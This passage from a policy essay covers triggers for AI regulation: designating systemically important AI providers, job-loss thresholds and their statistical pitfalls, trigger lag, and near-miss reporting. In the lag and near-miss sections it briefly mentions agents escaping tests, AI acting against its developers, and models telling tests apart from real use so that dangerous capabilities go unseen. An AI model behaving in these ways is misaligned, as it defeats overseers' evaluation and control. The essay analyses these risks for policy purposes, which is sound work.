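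For AI, the case suggests that legislators who set a threshold should also let regulators act on companies below it. For example, a small company might supply a component that most AI agents use to log in to other services. It would have few direct users and little revenue, and officials might not learn how much depended on it until it failed.

### Cloud companies and other suppliers to finance

Banks increasingly depend on outside technology companies, and European regulators have extended the idea of systemic importance to these suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets designate a supplier as critical. They consider four things:

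- how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and total assets of its customers
- how important those customers are, including whether they are systemically important banks
- how far customers rely on the supplier for critical functions
- how easily they could switch to another supplier

The criteria overlap heavily with the Basel categories, but the authorities no longer need the balance sheet of the company they are designating. They look at its customers' assets and how much those customers depend on it.

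The authorities also get the data from the suppliers' customers. Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, noting which ones support critical functions, and give it to its regulator. The authorities combine these registers to see how many firms depend on each supplier. This avoids the usual reliance on a company's own figures. Because the count comes from thousands of banks and insurers, a supplier can't make itself look less important by counting its users differently.

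In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, with 19 suppliers. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with telecoms, data and consulting companies. Supervisors can inspect these suppliers, demand information and recommend changes. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on that list. But the three big cloud companies all sell access to AI models, so part of the industry is covered indirectly. If a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, the register shows a contract with Amazon. Supervisors can ask Amazon whether the service is reliable, but Amazon did not train Claude and may not know why the model's answers changed after an update.

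Britain has a similar scheme, whose rules took effect in January 2025, but there the Treasury makes the designations. It can designate a supplier only if it concludes that the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, taking into account how essential the services are and how many firms use them. Like the American council, it can choose whether to designate and has no deadline. By January 2026 it had designated no suppliers, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the main cloud and AI providers by the end of the year.

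### Proposals to designate AI providers

The British committee's recommendation comes close to proposing that AI providers be designated as systemically important, though it covers only their services to finance. In 2019 two members of the US Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, made a similar proposal. They asked the oversight council to consider designating the leading cloud companies under a separate power over the systems that process payments. The council did not designate them.

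That power would not fit an AI developer well, and neither would the one used against MetLife, which covers only companies engaged mainly in financial activities. The council is at least studying the subject, and heard from its AI Working Group in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). But it would probably need a new law to designate OpenAI on the grounds that thousands of banks relied on it, and would certainly need one to do so on the grounds that hospitals did.

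A law of that kind would need something to replace the balance sheet. The Basel categories suggest some candidates.

| Basel category | Possible measure for an AI provider | Who has the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Share of all tasks that businesses give to AI models | Providers |
| Cross-border activity | Use outside the provider's home country | Providers |
| Interconnectedness | Number of businesses and software products that depend on its models | Customers, through registers of contracts |
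| Substitutability | Share of critical work that customers could not move within a day | Customers, through tests |
| Complexity | Number of outside systems that its agents can change without approval | Customers, partly |

Substitutability may deserve more weight than Basel gives it. Suppose provider A handles 40 percent of all business tasks, but its customers could move 90 percent of that work to a rival within an hour. Provider B handles 4 percent, all of it fraud checks for banks, and none of its customers could switch within a week. If either provider went down for a day, about 4 percent of all tasks would stop. Ranking by size would put A far ahead, and averaging the categories would only narrow the gap. Multiplying size by the share of work that customers cannot move would measure the harm more closely.

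Those figures would have to come from real tests, because customers may be wrong about how easily they can switch. A bank with contracts for two models might discover that both run in the same data centre. The second model might also respond differently to instructions that the bank's staff had spent a year refining for the first.

An AI provider could also do widespread harm without an outage, if its model gave the same bad advice to everyone. If two hundred lenders used the model to assess borrowers and an update made it too optimistic about one industry, they would all lend too much to that industry at once. A spare model would not help until someone noticed the mistake. A better measure of this danger would be the share of similar decisions that depend on one model without independent checking. Officials would therefore need at least two scores, since a provider could be easy to replace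 in an outage and still spread an error through a whole market.

Designation may also lead investors to assume that the government will rescue a bank, which lets the bank borrow cheaply and take more risk. The Basel Committee takes this side effect seriously, and the extra capital partly offsets it. If a government named three AI companies as essential, customers might see the label as a guarantee and depend on them even more. Rules that applied to every supplier of a service, such as fraud checks for banks, would avoid singling out companies. But they would cost small suppliers more, and would not address the risk from many different services relying on one model.

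Open models fit the scheme least well. Thousands of hospitals might run copies of the same model on their own computers, and a flaw in it could affect all of them. But if the developer closed down, the copies would keep working, and there might be no contract for a register to list. Officials could still ask hospitals which models they use for critical work, and so learn how many a flaw could affect, but they might have no company to designate.

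## Job losses as a trigger

Each bank on the global list has its own score, so supervisors know which one must hold more capital. Job losses are harder to use as a trigger because they appear in national statistics. An unemployment rate of 8 percent does not show which AI companies contributed to it, or whether AI contributed at all.

The harm from mistakenly blaming AI for job losses depends on what the trigger starts. A government could use job losses to decide when to help workers, for example with longer unemployment benefits, retraining or cash. It could also use them to decide when to restrict the companies that develop AI or the employers that adopt it. If high interest rates caused the job losses, the help would still go to people who had lost their jobs, but restrictions would slow down companies that did not cause the problem, probably during a recession.

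### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework for the United States that uses job losses in both ways. It has three tiers, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger.

| Unemployment | Support for workers | Measures aimed at companies |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants | Tax credits for employers that retrain workers and keep them |
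| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments once those run out | Regulations and incentives that slow the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly a universal basic income | Possibly new taxes, including levies on AI use |

Anthropic describes the support in some detail but says little about the regulations, except that they must apply to every firm in the field. A company that slowed down alone would lose its market to its competitors.

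American unemployment has reached 10 percent in only three periods since the Second World War: in 1982 and 1983, in October 2009, and for a few months in 2020. AI caused none of them, so a purely mechanical rule at that level would have been wrong every time. Anthropic instead wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, participation in the labour force and labour's share of national income as well as unemployment, and to set up a small unit to track AI's effects. That unit would presumably have to judge whether AI was responsible. The top tier is vaguer, since the "historical peak" could be the 14.8 percent of April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent of 1933.

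Anthropic sells AI, so it also has an interest in a high threshold for rules on AI companies. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, so about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work before Anthropic's middle tier began.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) suggests only support, in the form of cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". It gives no figures and does not explain how to separate AI-driven disruption from other disruption. OpenAI calls the ideas early and exploratory, and Axios judged many of them politically implausible unless the disruption became severe (*OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario*, 2026).

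Members of Congress have been more cautious. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, counts six bills on the subject introduced in the year to mid-March 2026. Their main priorities are to collect better data and support training. GovAI recommends going further, with labour policies that governments can scale up or down as AI's effects become clear. It warns that overreacting would waste money and that preparing too little would leave workers without help.

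### The formula for extended unemployment benefits

The United States already has an automatic trigger based on unemployment. Since 1970 the Extended Benefits programme has given people more weeks of unemployment insurance when joblessness in their state is high. The main trigger uses the insured unemployment rate (IUR), which is the number of people claiming unemployment insurance divided by the number of workers it covers. A state must pay 13 extra weeks if its average rate over the latest 13 weeks meets both of these conditions:

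IUR ≥ 5%

IUR ≥ 1.2 × (IUR one year earlier + IUR two years earlier) / 2

The earlier rates cover the same 13 weeks of the year, which removes seasonal effects. Comparing against earlier years limits the extra benefits to times when unemployment has risen.

That design works well for a recession, after which most jobs return, but badly for a lasting loss of jobs. Suppose a state's insured rate has been 3 percent for years, then AI pushes it to 5.5 percent and it stays there. In the first year, the rate is 1.8 times the earlier average and workers get the extra weeks. In the second year, the average has risen to 4.25 percent and the rate is still 1.3 times as high. In the third year, the average is 5.5 percent, the ratio is 1 and the extra weeks end, even though as many people are claiming benefits as in the first year.

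States can add other triggers. According to the *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015) from NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, all but 12 states had adopted an option that drops the comparison with earlier years once the insured rate reaches 6 percent. Another option uses the total unemployment rate, the figure in most news reports. It pays 13 weeks of benefits if that rate is at least 6.5 percent and at least 110 percent of its level in either of the previous two years. It pays 20 weeks if the rate is at least 8 percent, with the same comparison to earlier years.

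The choice of unemployment rate matters for AI. A graduate who cannot find a first job has no insurance claim, so she is 

counted in the total rate, if she is looking for work, but not in the insured rate. *Extended Benefit Triggers* (1994) found that triggers based on the total rate reached substantially more of the workers who had used up their regular benefits. The comparison with earlier years also had a major effect on how many people got help.

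Anthropic complains that these triggers take effect late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions in addition. It suggests an automatic extension that is uniform across states.

### The Sahm rule

The Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm, is meant to show early that a recession has begun. It is an indicator and not a law, though a legislature could write it into one. The rule looks for a quick rise in unemployment and ignores whether the level is high or low. As defined in Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, the calculation is:

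S = A − M

A is the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months, M is the lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months, and S is A minus M. The rule signals a recession when S is at least 0.5 percentage points. For example, if M is 4.0 percent and the latest three monthly rates are 4.3, 4.5 and 4.8 percent, then A is 4.53 percent and S is 0.53 percentage points, so the rule signals a recession. In September 2026, S was 0.00.

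The three-month average keeps one odd month from triggering the rule, and the 12-month limit means that only recent rises count. A slow rise can therefore continue indefinitely without passing the threshold. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year, S would stay at 0.4 while the rate went from 4 percent to 8 percent over a decade. The optional trigger for extended benefits would work better in this case. When the rate reached 6.5 percent, it would be 114 percent of its level two years before, so states that had adopted the option would start paying extended benefits.

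Neither formula contains anything about AI. A banking crisis, a pandemic and a wave of automation would all produce the same value of S if they raised unemployment equally fast. This is not a serious defect in a programme that helps unemployed people, since workers laid off in a banking crisis need help too.

### When jobs and unemployment fall together

The unemployment rate can also fail to show job losses at all. In November 2026 the number of American jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The labour force had shrunk by a million over the previous year.

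The unemployment rate counts only people who are working or looking for work. Suppose a town has 1,000 such people and 40 are unemployed, a rate of 4 percent. Then 20 more lose their jobs. If they all look for new ones, the rate rises to 6 percent. If they all give up looking or retire early, the rate is 40 out of 980, or 4.1 percent. A trigger set at 5 percent would be met only in the first case, even though the number of layoffs is the same.

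Adding participation to the trigger would help, but people also leave the labour force to study or retire. Economists disagreed about whether the November figures were bad. Rainey quotes one who called them "awesomely strong", on the grounds that nearly everyone who wanted a job had one.

AI may have contributed to the job losses in the November report, but totals like these cannot show whether it did. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, more than any other sector that Rainey lists, though hotels and restaurants are not the first places one would expect chatbots to replace people. Factories added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

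### Asking employers whether AI was the cause

If the statistics do not identify the cause, the government can ask employers. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act already requires American companies to notify workers and officials before large layoffs. In March 2025, New York added a question to its WARN form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology.

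According to the National Law Review, over 160 companies had filed notices after a little more than a year and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, but employers do name AI elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks job cuts and the reasons given for them, counted 142,393 U.S. cuts attributed to AI between January and November 2026. That was 21 percent of all the cuts it recorded and 2.6 times as many as a year earlier, as Giella reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

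These figures cover different places and companies, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But a trigger based on New York's form would have stayed at zero while one based on Challenger's count rose quickly. Both depend on what employers choose to say, and employers may have reasons to hide or exaggerate AI's role. An employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed also blamed the lack of guidance about what counts and whether employers must answer.

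California will ask for more detail. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951, which applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part". GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the text. The employer must state at the top of its notice that it concerns technological displacement, and must give:

- the number, occupations and locations of the jobs lost mainly to automation
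- the tasks that the technology will take over
- the type of AI or other technology involved

The state will publish a summary every quarter. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date.

The law will still miss many losses. A mass layoff means at least 50 people within 30 days, at a site with at least 75 employees. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), by the employment law firm Littler, notes that SB 951 did not change the existing coverage thresholds or penalties. A large company could therefore dismiss 40 people every two months, or 240 a year, without sending California a notice. The act also does not define "substantial part", so its meaning is open to argument.

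A more serious omission is halted hiring, since an employer that stops recruiting junior staff because AI does their work has laid nobody off. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final version only orders a report on the subject, due by January 2028, which may recommend such a notice.

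Other governments are trying similar methods. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 requires layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI. New York's legislature went further in June and approved a bill requiring businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects, according to Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

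US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The department would publish quarterly figures on layoffs, retraining and hiring tied to automation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025). The bill has not become law. The Senate sent it to its labour committee, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026.

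GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and a better form would not remove that doubt. Suppose a translation agency that uses no AI dismisses 60 people because its clients now use chatbots. AI caused the layoffs, but the agency has automated nothing and may truthfully leave the box on the form empty. If another company introduces AI in the same month that it loses its biggest customer, its managers may not know how many people they would have dismissed without AI.

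### Two studies of exposed occupations

Economists can avoid relying on employers' explanations by comparing jobs that AI can easily do with jobs it cannot. The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which Anthropic cites as evidence that AI is already affecting entry-level workers. It used monthly records from the largest American payroll software company and ranked occupations by how much of the work generative AI could do. By mid-2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

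That difference by age is the study's most informative finding, because a drop in demand for software should have hurt experienced programmers too. The researchers also compared jobs within the same firm in the same month, so a company making cuts throughout its workforce would not distort the result.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, covering 11 occupations that chatbots were expected to affect. They linked the answers to official records and compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

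Both studies could be right. The Danish study covered people who had jobs, while the American decline may come largely from companies hiring fewer people. Denmark and the United States also have different labour markets. Both studies describe the effects of chatbots up to 2024 or 2025, before companies could hand whole tasks to AI agents, so neither is a good guide to how many jobs AI is replacing now.

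### What a comparison group can and cannot establish

Both studies depend on a method called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form:

Estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in comparison jobs

If employment falls by 8 percent in exposed occupations and grows by 5 percent in the others, the estimated effect is −13 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. This avoids much of the problem with the unemployment rate, which reflects all causes of unemployment.

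Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI does not remove other causes that mainly affect the more exposed group. For example, technology companies hired heavily when interest rates were near zero and cut back when rates rose. Programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, so the comparison can attribute to AI a decline that partly came from interest rates. Researchers can exclude technology firms from the data, or check whether employment in the two groups moved together before ChatGPT's release, but they can never rule out every such cause.

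Workers also move between the groups. Suppose AI eliminates 10 of 100 exposed jobs and all 10 people find work in the comparison group, which grows from 100 jobs to 110. The formula gives −20 points, twice the true loss in the exposed occupations, although nobody is unemployed. The formula can also miss losses, because it gives zero if AI cuts employment by 10 percent in both groups. As AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, it will be harder to find unaffected jobs for the comparison group.

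Even a correct estimate shows only how employment in exposed occupations changed relative to other occupations. If employment stayed level in exposed occupations and grew by 13 percent in others, the estimate would again be −13 points, with no net job losses. A legislature would have to decide whether slower growth should count as displacement.

A law that used this method as a trigger would have to fix it in advance, as the Basel Committee fixes its score. The law would have to name the exposed occupations, the comparison group and the starting date, because a researcher who changed any of these could get a different answer from the same payroll records. Officials would also need data they mostly lack. Manning (2025) recommends frequent surveys of AI adoption and better tracking of how people move between jobs, and Anthropic proposes requiring AI companies, including itself, to report how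 customers use their models. These data could show whether jobs disappeared first where companies used AI most. Such a pattern would be stronger evidence than a ranking of what AI could do in theory.

### A trigger for one occupation or industry

A trigger based on the national unemployment rate can remain unmet even when a single occupation suffers severe job losses. Suppose an occupation employs 3 million Americans and a fifth of them lose their jobs within a year. In a labour force of around 170 million, if all 600,000 look for work and nothing else changes, the national unemployment rate rises by about 0.35 percentage points. That is too small a rise to meet the Sahm rule.

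A trigger based on employment in the occupation itself would detect a fall of 20 percent. It would also make the cause easier to judge, because officials could check what software employers had bought and what tasks it now performed. The fall would be better measured against the number of jobs expected from earlier trends, though forecasters would disagree about that number. Measuring from peak employment would make any decline look large, because employment in an industry that fluctuates is usually below its peak.

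Changes in job titles can also distort counts of job losses by occupation. If a company renames its customer service staff "AI supervisors" and pays them to check a chatbot's answers, official statistics might record a collapse in one occupation and rapid growth in another, even though the same people are still employed. Industry categories are more stable, but a bank's call centre is counted under banking, so job losses there could be hard to detect among the bank's other jobs.

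There is also a political argument against helping workers industry by industry. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to OpenAI's idea of temporary help for "industry-specific displacement". The think tank compares it to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, and blames that programme's strict eligibility rules for keeping people from getting benefits. A programme for AI could repeat that mistake by making every applicant prove that software had taken her job, which the laid-off translators would have trouble doing.

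That objection is strong against using an industry to decide who gets help, but weaker against using it to decide when help begins. If employment in customer service fell far below its expected level, the government could open retraining to anyone in the affected towns who had lost a job, whatever the reason. Officials would need evidence about the industry, but they wouldn't have to establish why each person lost their job.

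Duties for employers could work similarly. Once an industry passed its threshold, every large employer in it that used AI might have to give longer notice of layoffs or offer retraining. This modest burden would fall on companies that had at least some connection with the losses. Duties for AI developers are harder to justify on this basis. Call centres use models from several companies, often through another firm's software, and the developer of a general-purpose model does not decide how many people its customers dismiss. A developer could reasonably have to supply usage figures so that officials could study the job losses. But restricting its next model because of job losses in one industry would also hold back hospitals and laboratories that use the same model for other work.

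### Is displacement a sign of progress?

Many economists would object that job losses are a poor trigger for regulation, because technology raises living standards largely by letting fewer people do the same work. Farming once employed most workers in countries where it now employs a few percent, and hardly anyone wants those jobs back. If AI lets 50 people run a call centre that used to need 100, customers can pay less and the other 50 can do something more useful. The objection is stronger in a country with 4 percent unemployment and a shrinking labour force. A rule that slowed adoption there would keep people in jobs their employers no longer needed, while other employers could not find staff. Anthropic itself notes that subsidies for keeping workers can prop up unproductive firms.

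Anthropic's reply accepts that some displacement may be unavoidable and focuses on how fast it happens and who bears the losses. It cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, which supports steering or staggering a technology's introduction when the disruption is large and the gains can't be shared perfectly. Suppose automating an office gains its owners and customers $10 million a year and costs its former staff $6 million in wages. If the government could transfer $6 million to the staff at no cost, everyone could be at least as well off, and delay would only waste money. But unemployment benefits replace only part of a wage, and they run out. If the office automated over five years instead, some of the staff would retire or find other work in the meantime, so the losses would be smaller.

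The strength of the reply therefore depends on how well a government can compensate people. This is a reason to make support automatic and hold back restrictions until support has clearly failed. Anthropic also raises the problem that a company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals. It doesn't extend this point to countries, but a country that imposes restrictions alone may lose business too, especially in work like customer service that can move abroad.

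Anthropic also distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for labour. It warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if the fall is lasting, by tying people's income more tightly to jobs that are not coming back. Either could produce an unemployment rate of 10 percent, so whoever applied the trigger would have to judge which it was before choosing the remedy.

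## How late impact triggers act

A government that waited for unemployment to reach 10 percent would also be acting late. By then, employers would have adopted the technology and cut staff or stopped hiring, and statisticians would have collected and published the figures. A trigger's lag is the time from when a harm starts, or a threshold is crossed, to when a duty takes effect. Every impact trigger has a lag, and it protects people less as that lag grows.

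### From first use to a legal duty

Seven steps lead from a new AI service to a duty based on its effects. People start using the service, it harms someone, somebody notices, and somebody reports it. Investigators then confirm the report, an authority declares the threshold met, and the duty takes effect, usually after companies have had time to prepare. A trigger based on user numbers can apply before the service has harmed anyone.

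Three recent cases give a rough idea of how long these steps take.

| Step | Users: ChatGPT search in the EU | Incidents: the breach of Hugging Face | Jobs: young workers in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use crosses the threshold, or harm begins | About April 2025 | July 2026 | Some time after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 |
| Someone notices and reports it | 6 months | Days | Up to 3 years |
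| Officials confirm it and declare the threshold met | 10 months | Unfinished after more than 4 months | Economists still disagree |
| The duty takes effect | 4 months | No such duty exists | No such duty exists |
| Total | About 20 months | More than 4 months so far | Up to 4 years so far |

The April date is an estimate that assumes a steady rate of growth. ChatGPT search averaged 41.3 million EU users in the six months to March 2025 and almost three times as many in the next six, so the average would have passed 45 million in mid-April. The public didn't learn this until October, because the Digital Services Act requires a new figure only every six months. More frequent figures and a deadline for the Commission's decision could have removed most of the lag, because nobody had to investigate an injury or prove what caused it.

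Enforcement can add years. According to PPC Land, the Commission opened proceedings against Temu five months after designating it, issued preliminary findings nine months later and fined the company ten months after that.

How quickly an incident trigger acts depends mostly on how easy the harm is to recognise. American officials suspended RotaShield within eleven months of licensing it, while rofecoxib stayed on sale for more than five years. In the Hugging Face case, detection took days but confirmation has taken months.

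Job losses take the longest to establish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found no effect on overall employment and only some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Even the Sahm rule, which economists designed to detect recessions quickly, takes months. If unemployment has been steady at 4 percent and then rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, the rule signals a recession in the sixth month, when the rate is 4.6 percent.

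### Growth during the lag

Use keeps growing while officials wait. If it doubles every d months and the lag lasts L months, a service that has just reached a threshold of T users will have U users when the duty takes effect:

U = T × 2^(L/d)

If the threshold is 10 million and use doubles every 6 months, use doubles three times during an 18-month lag and reaches 80 million. If use doubles once a year, it reaches about 28 million.

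Harm accumulates throughout the lag, so total use over that period matters as well as the number of users at the end. The service that doubles every six months accumulates about 606 million user-months (one person's use for one month each) before the duty begins. About 57 percent of them fall in the last six months, so shortening the lag from 18 months to 12 would avoid more than half of the exposure.

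OpenAI's last declared figure before the designation of ChatGPT was 159.1 million users, about 3.5 times the threshold. The formula would have predicted nearly 800 million, more than the union's population of about 450 million. In mid-2025 the average was doubling about every four months, and at that rate use would have grown about 17-fold in the sixteen and a half months between April 2025 and the designation. Growth slowed instead, as it had to once the service had reached a large share of the population.

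The formula is therefore most useful for young services. A threshold set at a tenth of the population also limits the damage from a long lag, because no service can grow past ten times the threshold. A threshold based on the number of tasks AI agents perform would lack this limit, because one person can run hundreds of agents.

A legislature could compensate for the lag by lowering the threshold. For the duty to apply to the service in the first example when it has 10 million users, the threshold would have to be 1.25 million. But the duty would then also apply to the many services that pass 1.25 million users and never come near 10 million.

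All these figures apply only if the law already exists. If legislators start work only after the harm appears, the lag is much longer. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

### Harm that comes without warning

For some harms, even a short lag may be too long. The main objection to impact triggers has three premises:

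- Some harms from AI are irreversible.
- Such a harm may occur without smaller ones before it.
- A trigger that needs harm cannot prevent the first one.

If all three are true, a legislature should not rely on recorded harm to control these dangers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a similar argument about capabilities, which governments often discover only after a developer has trained or even released the model.

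Some harms are irreversible. Nobody can undo a death, and a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. But the company that runs a closed model can change it for every user within hours, and finding and compensating victims can at least partly repair much of the damage from bad advice or unfair decisions.

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt AI partly because of this distinction. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that if regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. A summary of his argument, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds the condition that someone must be able to reverse the rollout or fix the problems later. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating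 Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption while society learns about the risks. In their model, if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when technical progress is faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. In their model, a firm can scale a technology up but never back down. The firm may ignore some of the harm to others or take more than its share of the gains, and it may know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and a firm with private bad news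 can still go more slowly.

In the growth formula, a speed limit makes d longer. If the law allowed the service in the earlier example to double only once a year, it would have 28 million users at the end of the lag instead of 80 million. A cap gives regulators an option between waiting and prohibition, but they still have to choose its level. The proof guarantees only that society does at least as well as it would if the regulator made the decisions itself with what it knows, which may be very little.

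The second premise, that a large harm may come without smaller ones first, is true of only some dangers. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice will probably injure a few people before it injures thousands. A person who uses a model to help make a biological weapon may do nothing visible until the attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists events that could serve as warnings, including a small disaster, an AI system that slowly gathers resources, and one that tries and fails to act against its developers' intentions. The 2026 laboratory incidents were warnings of roughly this kind, and they show that dangerous behaviour can first appear in a limited form, but it may not always do so.

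Companies may also ignore a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a limited disaster changes little. The harm from a future disaster is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a developer compares the two positions. A warning can even speed up the race if each developer rates its own odds above its rivals'. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are some evidence against this model, although neither lasted more than two weeks. The model makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to bring in new liability rules. This exception supports writing the consequences into law beforehand, so that a warning changes what a company stands to lose.

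The third premise, that a trigger requiring harm cannot prevent the first harm, is true by definition, but it applies only to triggers based on harm. A trigger can instead use a user count, a score like the Basel Committee's, or events that come before harm.

### Near misses as early measures

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an agent breaks out of a test and someone stops it before it does any damage. If near misses are much more common than disasters and have the same causes, a regulator can learn from them sooner.

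Suppose the industry has ten near misses a year and one serious disaster for every hundred near misses, or about one disaster a decade. If the danger tripled, a regulator that counted only disasters might need many years to notice. A regulator that counted near misses could raise an alarm when there were 18 or more in a year. If near misses are independent, the Poisson formula gives a false alarm in about 1.4 percent of years and about a 99 percent chance of detecting the tripled danger within a year.

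However, the number of near misses can also rise because safety has improved. If a company installs software that stops twice as many escaping agents before they do damage, it will record more near misses and have fewer disasters. A regulator would need to know how far each event got and what stopped it. It would also need to check whether near misses and disasters have the same causes, since a hundred cases of agents deleting the wrong files may not help predict harm from biological weapons.

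Existing laws require reporting of only part of this information. California's law covers a few events that harm nobody, but the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. Some useful precursors, such as blocked requests for help with a pathogen, appear only in company logs. An EU trigger based on near misses would therefore need a broader reporting duty.

Developers can also test for precursors before release. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Regulators who rely on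 early tests will therefore still need evidence from actual use.

### The case against acting early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the difficulty of controlling a new technology. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this is partly because people and institutions adjust to the technology, and those who benefit from it resist control.

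Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI policymakers, in which capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Waiting can leave society exposed, but acting too early can entrench ineffective or harmful rules. The EU's compute threshold is a small example of entrenchment, as it is unchanged after more than a year of argument.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against early restrictions on the grounds that rules tend to freeze the categories that exist when legislators write them. For instance, a law might label all of insurance "high-risk", although the industry uses AI both to decide claims and to read scanned forms. Uses that nobody has imagined yet may also end up in the wrong category.

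Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives the example of US encryption policy. The US government once restricted exports of encryption, proposed requiring "backdoors" that would let it read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Early rules can do a lot of harm if they are wrong, even if a government later repeals them.

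Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For cyberattacks, this includes helping hospitals and power grids use AI to find their own weaknesses. For biological weapons, it includes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking of dangerous materials. These defences work whichever model attackers use, even if they use none. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions on leading developers gain less time than they seem to, because openly available models are only months behind.

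Resilience fits well with impact triggers, since Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for it include early warning systems and compulsory reports of adverse events. But resilience takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government has done little so far, that attackers briefly had a large advantage in the early years of the internet, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their wider view that AI will spread slowly, along with their claim that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress.

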